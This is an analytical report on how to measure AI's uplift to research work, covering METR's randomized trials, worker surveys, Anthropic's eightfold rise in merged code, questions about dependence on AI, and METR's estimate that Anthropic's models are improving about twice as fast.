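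A newer kind of trial compares people using different AI models, so nobody has to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone did the same task with one of two Anthropic models, assigned at random. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

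This task is AI research, unlike most of the jobs in the 2025 trial. But the result compares one model with another, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. It also covers only one task, which has a clear measure of success.

### Asking people

Surveys are much cheaper than trials and can cover many kinds of work. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, doctoral students and managers. It asked one question about speed and three about value, which it defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable".

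The Financial Times' *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* gives the wording of the value questions. The first was how many copies of the respondent, with the same skills but no AI, the team would need to hire to replace them. The second was how many months the respondent would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The third was what fraction of their current value respondents could produce if AI tools became unavailable. Someone who answers "half" to the third question is reporting a twofold uplift.

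The median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2, and the median for speed was 3. METR intended the questions about months and about fractions to produce equivalent answers, but the answers differed, so the wording alone changes the result noticeably.

One of the value questions also covered other years. The median respondent put their uplift at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. The March 2025 figure is doubtful. METR's trial was under way that month, and its developers wrongly believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, which would make them 1.25 times as fast. The survey's respondents were mostly different people doing different work, but they may have made the same mistake.

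The trial allows a rough correction for this. Its developers believed they were 1.25 times as fast but were actually 0.84 times as fast (1 ÷ 1.19), so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents overestimated by the same factor, the true median would be 2 instead of 3. But there is no strong reason to expect the same error in both groups, and METR knows of no other study that has compared surveys with measurements for the same people and quantity.

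METR's own staff reported lower gains in value than any other group. METR tentatively thinks the most likely explanation is that they had learned from the trial to distrust their impressions. They may also have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do. METR also examined seven respondents who had answered ten or more to at least two of the value questions. It could find public work by only two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

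The sample is another weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, while a much higher share of its own staff and their contacts did. Heavy AI users reported larger gains, and they may also be more willing to fill in a long survey about AI.

Reported gains are larger inside Anthropic. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its model Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had little confidence in an earlier staff survey that Anthropic cited in a risk report, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The March poll had a larger sample, but respondents still had to guess how much they would have produced without AI.

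### Why faster work can add less value

People change what they do when AI makes some tasks faster, so the gain in speed differs from the gain in value. METR (2026) distinguishes three kinds of uplift and illustrates them with an engineer who writes documents and code changes. Before AI, a document took one hour and a code change took five. With AI, each takes one hour. The engineer spends half of an eight-hour day on each kind of work, so in a typical day they used to produce four documents and 0.8 of a code change, and now produce four of each.

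| Kind of uplift | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks: how much faster the old day's work would go now | 8 hours ÷ 4.8 hours | 1.7 |
| Value: how much more the new day's work is worth | 4 ÷ 1.8 | 2.2 |
| New tasks: how much longer the new day's work would have taken before | 24 hours ÷ 8 hours | 3.0 |

For the middle row, METR assumes that the value of a day's work is the square root of the number of documents times the number of code changes. This means that the engineer needs both, and that each extra code change adds less value unless the number of documents also rises. Under this assumption, the old day was worth about 1.8 and the new one 4.

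If an engineer truthfully says "this would have taken me three times as long", the value of their work has therefore risen by much less than a factor of three. Uplift in value lies between the other two measures as long as people choose their tasks well. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the model behind this ordering. Economists have long used the same model to study how shoppers respond to price changes.

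The gap can be far wider. An academic might spend 36 hours of a 40-hour week working as before and use AI in the other four to build a personal website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the academic is 3.9 times as fast by the new-task measure, but the only extra output is the website. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. Such tasks may help explain why METR (2026) estimated time savings of between 1.5 and 13 times for seven of its technical staff who used Claude Code in January 2026. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true uplift.

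Even a correct figure for one person's value may not apply to the whole team. The Financial Times newsletter cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros, a software company, showing that AI increased the amount of code, but review and testing took longer and failures after release became more common. If three colleagues have to check an engineer's extra code, the time they spend offsets part of the engineer's gain. METR advises companies to survey managers or productivity researchers rather than individual workers, because it thinks their answers about value might be better grounded and less biased.

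### Counting code

Counting output does not rely on opinions. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The figure had been flat from 2021 to 2024, so a comparison with any of those years gives a similar result.

It is tempting to conclude that Anthropic's engineers work eight times as fast, but coding is only part of their job. Suppose a project takes one unit of time and coding takes up a share *p* of it. If AI makes coding *s* times as fast and changes nothing else, the coding now takes *p/s* and the other work still takes 1 − *p*. Dividing the old time by the new gives Amdahl's law as a formula:

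speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p/s*)

If coding was half of the work and is now eight times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.0625 = 0.5625 of its former time. That is a speed-up of about 1.8, close to the limit of 2 that would be reached if coding took no time at all. Anthropic has run into this kind of limit because Claude now writes so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

The share *p* has to be the share of time before AI arrived. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, considers measuring it afterwards instead, which changes the answer a lot. If engineers spend half of their time today on coding that AI makes eight times as fast, today's work would have taken 0.5 + 8 × 0.5 = 4.5 times as long without AI. This is the uplift on the tasks they do now, while the earlier result of 1.8 is the uplift on the tasks they did before AI.

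The formula also can't fully explain Anthropic's figure. It assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of code, so code can grow only as fast as the number of projects, which at most doubles if coding was half of the work. Anthropic's code grew eightfold, so engineers now write at least four times as much code for each unit of other work. The additional code may be useful, or much of it may be waste.

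### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa starts from the first possibility and asks how much more a researcher achieves in total. The simplest model is a Cobb–Douglas function that combines code with everything else a researcher does:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Kwa sets the exponent β, the share of time that went to coding before AI, at one half. If researchers produce eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, their research output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or 2.83. This is between 1.8 and 4.5, as an uplift in value should be.

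Cobb–Douglas makes a particular assumption about how easily code can substitute for other work. If a researcher has an idea for a new training method, extra code might allow ten quick experiments to replace a week of careful thought, or it might be useless without the thought. Kwa therefore also uses a more general function, in which the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one kind of work replaces the other. An elasticity of one gives Cobb–Douglas. At zero, the two kinds of work must come in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and the model reduces to the bottleneck formula.

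For each elasticity, Kwa works out how much faster coding must have become for researchers to produce eight times as much code, assuming they divide their time in the best way.

| Elasticity | Coding speed per hour | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible: code can at most double | – | – |
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
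| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift depends little on how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding and have many hours left for other work, so coding must have become extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller gain in coding speed is enough to produce that much.

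That the two effects cancel almost exactly is a coincidence. Near an elasticity of one, the change in the logarithm of the uplift is roughly

β(1 − β) × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*] × (change in elasticity)

where *M* is the factor by which code has increased. The part in square brackets is zero when ln *M* is 2, which means *M* is about 7.4. At *M* = 8 it is only 0.08, so raising the elasticity by one changes the uplift by about 2%. For a much larger or smaller rise in code, the answer would depend far more on the elasticity, which nobody has measured.

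In Kwa's next model, AI speeds up writing routine code more than writing critical code, where mistakes have serious consequences. If researchers split their coding time equally between the two before using AI, and AI let them write routine code about 23 times as fast but critical code only 2.8 times as fast, the uplift would be 2.49. Across the mixtures that Kwa finds plausible, it ranges from 2.33 to 2.66. None of these models includes any benefit from AI in work other than coding. If AI also made that work 1.3 times as productive, the Cobb–Douglas estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

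The main objections are about the quality of the code and how people spend their time. AI often uses more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for this with Kwa's central figure of 1.83 reduces the increase in code from 8 times to 4.4 times, and the model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the recent growth, because newer models don't seem much wordier than older ones. Code per person had risen to 2.5 times the baseline by late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and then more than tripled within two quarters.

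Some of the new code may also do little for research. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that maps a project's tasks and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. If AI code is 1.83 times as long and half of it is worth almost nothing, eight times as much code contains only 2.2 times as much useful code, and Cobb–Douglas gives an uplift of only about 1.5. Anthropic's codebase also includes its products, so some of the growth may be unrelated to improving its models.

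The assumption that researchers divide their time in the best way is the most important and the hardest to check. Kwa reasons that if extra code were nearly useless, researchers would not produce so much of it, so code must be a reasonable substitute for other work. A sceptic could instead assume that other work is a hard bottleneck and conclude from the same eightfold rise that researchers are producing code that adds little. They might do so because directing an AI is fun, or because visible output feels like progress. The developers in METR's trial believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, and people who are wrong about this will not divide their time well. Kwa accepts that this is a weakness, but thinks that Anthropic's staff have far more experience with AI than those developers had.

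Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. That is a reasonable central guess, but the evidence doesn't rule out a figure below 2. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers divide their time and by having people or AI remove unnecessary lines from a sample of old and new code.

### Choosing a method

A trial is the best way to measure how much AI changes the time a task takes, because it is the only one of the three methods that includes people working without AI. But trials are slow, and they become harder to run as fewer people agree to work without AI. Comparing two models on the same task, as METR's pilot does, is now a more practical way to track whether each new model helps researchers more than the last.

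Surveys are better suited to measuring value, since only people who know the work can judge what it is worth. Companies should therefore ask about value instead of speed, and ask managers too. METR also wants to survey the same people repeatedly, which would show whether the gain of 2.5 they expected for March 2027 is close to what they report then.

Output counts are best for detecting a change in how people work. A company can easily update them every day, and a jump as large as Anthropic's must reflect a real change. Using the counts to estimate how much faster researchers work requires assumptions about the quality of the code and the value of work other than code.

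## Researchers who say they could not work without AI

If AI has become essential to AI research, researchers should be able to say so. A forecaster could survey them and treat it as a milestone when a majority say they could not do their work without AI tools. The survey would be easy to run, but small changes in the question's wording could move the share who say this from almost nobody to almost everybody.

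### How the wording changes the answer

The same researcher can look independent of AI or unable to give it up in a survey, depending on the question. For example, someone who learned to program in 2015 and whose AI agent now writes nearly all of their code will probably say they could work without AI, because they did so for years. But they may say they would be unwilling to, and they will almost certainly say they would be slower.

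The answer also depends on what the researcher considers their work. Someone whose job is now to direct ten AI agents can't do that job without agents, even if the agents add little. The OpenAI team that banned itself from writing code by hand would have said on its first day that it could not work without AI, because of that rule.

Many researchers would also say they could not work without email or a search engine. Email is hard to give up mainly because everyone else uses it. If 70% of researchers said they could not work without AI, the figure would mean little unless the same people had also answered the same question about email.

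The choice of respondents matters just as much. In a survey of 3,200 researchers by the academic publisher Elsevier, about 58% used AI, up from 34% a year earlier, according to *Elsevier reports*, an article in Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology. The other 42% did not use AI, so they could not depend on it. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) cites an Anthropic survey of 1,260 social scientists, in which more than 80% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents. At the leading AI companies, by contrast, AI writes most of the code. We would therefore learn little about the people who build AI from a survey of researchers in general.

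### What surveys have asked

No published survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked AI researchers whether they could work without AI. The closest surveys mostly cover software developers, and each asks a slightly different question.

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. The second questionnaire, which 101 engineers completed, asked how disappointed they would be if they lost their AI tools. Disappointment is a poor measure of dependence, because people can need a tool they don't enjoy. The engineers consistently said that AI made them more productive, but their experience of the work got worse, especially their ability to concentrate without interruption. The survey included only people who already used AI assistants, so it could not show how many engineers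 manage without them.

*Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) asked, more neutrally, what the impact of no longer using AI would be. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 61.3% of developers said their reliance on AI tools had grown since they adopted them, and 14.5% said it had fallen. These figures don't show how much developers rely on the tools, since someone who went from using AI once a month to once a week would count among the 61.3%.

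De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model*, distinguish three behaviors that a careless survey question would mix together. They define dependence as making a tool part of one's routine because it is useful, overreliance as trusting it more than its abilities justify, and addiction as compulsive use despite harm. The 119 software practitioners they surveyed mostly described dependence. Some turned to AI before documentation or colleagues, but they kept checking its output. The survey was designed to describe people's experiences, so it doesn't estimate what share of developers depend on AI.

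The most useful figures come from METR's survey of technical workers, which included a question about losing AI. The survey's median uplifts in value were 1.4x to 2x. If these are read as answers to that question, the typical respondent would still produce between half and about 70% as much value without AI, which is a large loss but far from being unable to work.

### Why dependence and output can move separately

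Using the uplift from AI to estimate what people would lose without it, or the reverse, assumes that they would go back to working as they did before they had it. They might not, as in the example of the imaginary team whose members no longer knew their own code. Suppose three researchers each completed ten experiments a month before they used AI.

| What AI changed | Experiments a month now | Experiments a month if AI disappeared | Uplift | Loss without AI |
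|---|---|---|---|---|
| It writes code that the researcher no longer understands | 10 | 6 | 1.0 | 40% |
| It built software that keeps working without it | 20 | 19 | 2.0 | 5% |
| It does half of each month's work | 20 | 10 | 2.0 | 50% |

The loss in the top row can keep growing while output stays flat, because code that only the AI can easily change builds up each month.

If the three answered METR's question truthfully, they would say that without AI they could produce 60%, 95% and 50% of their current value. These answers convert to uplifts of 1.7, 1.05 and 2, but only the last is right. A question about losing AI therefore can't replace one about what AI has added, and a good survey would include both.

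### A better question

A question that measures dependence could read as follows:

> Think of the work you did over the past three months. Suppose you and your colleagues lost all chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents for four weeks, but kept everything else, including software that AI has already written for you. What percentage of your usual work, judged by its value to your team, would you complete in those four weeks? What if you lost web search instead and kept AI?

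The three-month window comes from DORA's *Survey Questions*, a questionnaire for software teams, and gives people a definite period of work to think about. DORA's answer options for productivity range from "extremely decreased" to "extremely increased". A percentage is better here because people can mean different things by "extremely", and because it can show gradual change that a yes-or-no answer would miss.

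The question imagines respondents losing AI for four weeks, which is too long to fill with meetings and reading but too short to hire staff or relearn old skills. Their colleagues lose it too, because otherwise respondents could pass the work to someone who still had it. Respondents keep the software AI has already written, so their answers measure continuing dependence on AI separately from past gains. The question asks about value because a researcher without AI would drop the least useful tasks first.

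Listing the tools matters because "AI" has no fixed meaning. Until 2025, Stack Overflow's yearly survey asked developers about "AI tools in your development process", but in 2026 it asked about "AI tools or AI agents in your role at work", according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*. The definition of a professional developer also changed in 2026. Part of any change in the results between 2025 and 2026 may come from the new wording. A question about dependence should keep the same text every year, apart from additions to the list of tools.

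The last sentence lets readers compare AI with an ordinary tool. If researchers expected to complete 60% of their work without AI and 65% without web search, AI would be about as hard to give up as search. The organisers should ask a random sample of research staff at AI companies and publish the response rate and the spread of answers. Even then, respondents would be guessing about a situation that many of them have not experienced for years.

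### Developers who would not work without AI

People's behaviour gives a check on such guesses. METR got one by accident in the follow-up to its 2025 trial.

The new trial began in August 2025. METR recruited ten developers from the original study and 47 new ones, who had a median of ten years' experience and submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. As before, METR randomly assigned whether developers could use AI for each task, but it paid them $50 an hour, down from $150.

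| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the later results rules out that AI made no difference, because both intervals include zero, although the estimates did shift from AI slowing developers down to AI speeding them up. The ten developers who returned were also the ones willing to give up AI for half of their tasks, so they are a poor match for the original group.

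METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this mainly on conversations with them. It calls the trial's data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. More developers than before had declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

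Other problems affected the tasks that developers did submit. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Those who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long a task took, because they worked on something else while they waited. Some developers' work also differed in quality with and without AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation it included. METR considers these problems less serious than the missing people and tasks.

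This example shows how refusals hide a gain. Suppose ten developers each do the same number of jobs, and every job takes ten hours without AI. With AI, five of them need nine hours per job. Three need nine hours for half of their jobs and five hours for the other half. The last two need two hours per job.

| Who and what the trial includes | Average time with AI | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|
| All ten developers and all their jobs | 7 hours | 30% |
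| The two who gain most refuse | 8.25 hours | 17.5% |
| The next three also hold back their five-hour jobs | 9 hours | 10% |

Everyone who stays in this trial follows the rules and reports their time correctly, but the measured saving is a third of the true one. Recruiting a thousand more developers would make the result look more precise, but it would not correct the error if the same kinds of people refused and the same kinds of jobs were missing.

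METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. It adds that refusals and withheld tasks seem to be in the minority, which limits the bias. The conclusion holds only if the people who refused gain more from AI than the others. They probably do, but the original trial found that developers can misjudge their own gains, and some may have refused simply because they enjoyed using AI.

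The refusals are evidence of dependence on AI, but only in the sense that these developers chose not to work without it. They could have done so, since most had learned to program long before AI could help them. The pay cut also makes the refusals hard to interpret. METR judges from interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main reason for them, though lower pay probably contributed. A trial that randomly offered some developers $50 an hour and others $150 could separate the two reasons, and would also show how much money it takes to get someone to give up AI.

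### A staff survey about replacing researchers

AI companies can survey their own researchers, who see the newest models first. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) relied heavily on one such survey to argue that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. The company's tests could no longer rule out that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, matched an entry-level researcher. Anthropic had decided that ruling this out required a score below 0.6 on a set of research tasks, and the model scored 0.613.

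Anthropic surveyed 16 of its technical staff. It asked whether the model had a more than 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. According to the report, none thought so. They said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

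METR agreed in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was very low, but found that the survey did little to show it. The lowest answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the published result would have been the same whether they all put the chance at 40% or at 1%. A 40% chance that AI could replace entry-level researchers within three months would be hard to reconcile with a "very low" risk.

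The count was also wrong. Five of the 16 had at first chosen a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of another threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. But one of the five never answered the question directly, so the correct result was 15 who thought replacement unlikely and one missing answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

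Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could bias the results in one direction, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. The academic Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, saw clear potential for groupthink and social pressure. Anthropic told staff in the survey's introduction that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and it put the key question under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and either adding an option below 1% or letting respondents enter any percentage.

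METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion mainly because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a field of research. It also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without completely replacing anyone, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. The survey covers an older model. By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting signs that its models' ability to automate research was accelerating, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

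Even a perfect version of this survey would not measure dependence, because people can depend on a tool that could not replace them. Accountants, for example, may be unable to work without spreadsheets. Conversely, a company might have a model that could replace its junior researchers, but it would not depend on the model if it was not yet using it. Almost all of the 16 Anthropic staff thought that the model was unlikely to replace a junior colleague soon, yet at least half thought that it had at least doubled their own output.

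### Outages and lost skills

When an AI service fails for a few hours, all its users lose access, including people who would never volunteer for a trial. A company could compare how much code its staff merged and how many experiments they started during an outage with the figures for the same hours in other weeks. This would avoid the refusals that spoiled METR's trial, but the company would need to interpret the results carefully.

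Suppose a team normally merges 40 code changes every half-day. During an afternoon outage it merges 10, and the next morning it merges 65. Its output fell by 75% that afternoon, but by only about 6% over both half-days (75 changes instead of the usual 80), because most of the delayed work was finished the next morning. A short outage can also understate dependence, because people may have enough reading and planning to fill an afternoon but not a month, or may switch to another company's model. Outages that last for days and affect every model a team can use would be much more informative.

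Loss of skill is slower and harder to observe. To measure it, researchers would need to test programmers without AI before and after months of using it, and compare them with similar programmers who had used it less. Asking programmers whether they worry about it is much easier. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 73.7% of the practitioners surveyed named over-dependence on AI as a challenge, and 64.2% named the loss of skills. According to the study, these answers don't establish a measurable change in ability. Someone can also name a risk because they see it in colleagues or have read about it.

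The same study found habits that should slow the loss. Almost 90% of respondents said they always or often checked AI-generated code, and 19 of the 20 people interviewed tried to understand unfamiliar work before handing it to AI. But one interviewee said their level of thinking had "dropped a lot" and admitted to sometimes submitting AI-written code without proper review.

Another interviewee had used AI to build a project with technology they didn't know, and could check what the program did but not the code itself. They lacked the skill because they had never learned it, not because they had lost it. As more people enter AI research having always worked with AI, "I could not do my work without it" will become literally true for more researchers. If such newcomers replaced a tenth of the field each year, about 27% of researchers would be in that position after three years, even if AI tools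 did not improve.

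## Whether AI companies are improving their models faster

AI-written papers and apps, surveys and timed tasks are indirect measures of whether AI is making AI models improve faster. Researchers can also try to measure this directly, but they need a unit of progress and an estimate of how fast models would be improving without AI's help, and both are hard to get.

### Measuring the pace

The usual unit of progress is effective compute, the training computation that older methods would have needed for the same result. In an example from METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, a company doubles the computation in its training run and better methods halve the computation needed for a given result, so effective compute grows fourfold. The study's definition allows developers about three months to adapt the old methods to the larger scale.

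Effective compute grows by multiplication, so its pace depends on how long it takes to grow by a given factor. If it used to grow tenfold each year, then at twice the pace it grows tenfold every six months. Over a full year, it grows a hundredfold rather than twentyfold.

The progress multiplier is the pace with AI's help divided by the pace without it. Nobody can observe the pace without AI, because every leading company now uses it. Researchers therefore divide today's pace by a past pace to get the acceleration, then estimate how much of it AI caused. Suppose a company's pace has doubled, but would have risen by 20% without AI because it hired more people. The acceleration is 2, but the progress multiplier is 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7.

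It is also hard to decide when two models perform equally well. A test that challenges the new model may be far too difficult for the old one. Researchers have often compared models by how well they predict text, but this misses much of what companies now add after the main training run, such as the ability to reason at length. In its pilot, METR imagined a panel of experts who would judge how much economic value each model could produce. In practice, companies use indices that combine many benchmarks.

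### What forecasters expected in 2025

METR ran the pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", who had excellent records forecasting other subjects. The main question was whether effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would require at least three times the earlier pace.

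The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought that physical computing capacity was unlikely to grow much faster, and that improvements made after the main training run were the most likely to speed up.

METR then asked how various test results would change these forecasts. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18%, while the experts' would barely move, to 20.5%. Neither group would change its forecast much if AI outperformed people on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks that take about a day, because many participants already expected that to happen by 2027.

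The study's sample of eighteen people is very small, and only five of the eight experts had a relevant advanced degree or research experience in machine learning. On several questions the participants' answers differed by a factor of a thousand or more, and some participants may have misunderstood the definition of effective compute. The study is mainly useful as a record that, in August 2025, neither group thought a threefold acceleration was likely.

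### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A year later, METR was able to study the question inside a company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. METR relies on donations, Chan and Huamani reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

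The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI. The index estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It included models that Anthropic never released, dating each from the day most employees could use it.

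| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes largely from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. These assumptions matter because a rise from 90% to 95% on a benchmark is a small step if the remaining questions are only slightly harder than the rest, and a large one if they are much harder. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the index alone can't rule out that the pace has hardly changed.

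METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, which would suggest that 1.9 overstates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so comparing it with them would understate its progress.

A single jump could also look like a lasting acceleration. Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, scored far above Anthropic's earlier models. If the jump came from an unusually large training run, progress could have returned to its old pace afterwards.

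The unreleased models make it less likely that the apparent acceleration was only a single jump at Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still fit that explanation, but the internal models do not. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, tested a mixture of the two explanations by having an AI model redraw METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a new trend. The new trend was 1.63 times as steep as the old one, or 1.69 times if it began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos. These are informal fits to a few points, but they suggest that a jump explains only part of the increase.

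### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but thinks other factors probably mattered a lot when the acceleration began in late 2025. It is confident that training computation did not start growing faster, which rules out one alternative explanation.

AI could have this effect by making it easier to test ideas. One researcher told METR that some experiments used to seem not worth a day or two of coding, and that people now test many more ideas with AI's help. But another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. In informal emoji polls, staff said they felt about 12 times as fast with the best internal model, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

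The 80% is therefore a judgment, and as Cotra points out, outsiders cannot retrace it because Anthropic redacted the reasons. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so the progress multiplier is about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) arrive at the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They work at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. They calculate that this multiplier is five months ahead of the scenario.

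The result is sensitive to both inputs. If the pace of progress doubled but AI caused only half of the increase, the multiplier would be 1.33. If the pace rose by a factor of 1.4 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the multiplier would be 1.3.

For now, AI mostly speeds up research by helping people. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

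### What Anthropic kept back

The redactions that METR disclosed cover some of the most useful evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving, intermediate measures from its research, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computation between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about that division.

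METR disclosed two reasons it might be biased. One team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

Even with the complete evidence, benchmark scores would not fully measure useful work. The estimate applies to "well-specified" tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable answer. A company could double the rate at which its models improve on such tasks without speeding up their improvement at choosing research questions. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, agents completed all the engineering for two research projects but did badly at deciding what evidence they needed. METR says it is uncertain how closely progress on well-specified tasks tracks progress in the wider world.

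### OpenAI's account of its own research

OpenAI also published an account in 2026 of how AI is accelerating its research, in which it warned that counts of code and experiments are hard to interpret. Anthropic's eightfold rise in code is similarly hard to interpret. When experiments are easy to run, people are also tempted to run ones that they would once have ruled out by thinking for an hour. Running ten times as many is a great advance if the extra ones are as informative as the old ones, but otherwise it wastes computation.

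OpenAI's account also includes a chart of how much AI its researchers use. By dprkay's reading, use by a researcher at the 90th percentile (one who uses more AI than 90% of colleagues) doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to about $7,500 a day. That shows how heavily some researchers now rely on AI agents, but it measures cost. It can't replace an estimate like METR's, because use could double without the models improving any faster.

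### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in computation or other inputs.

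In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

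METR was right about this. "Not yet by a factor of 2" sounds well below the threshold, and readers couldn't have known that the company's own best guess was almost at it.

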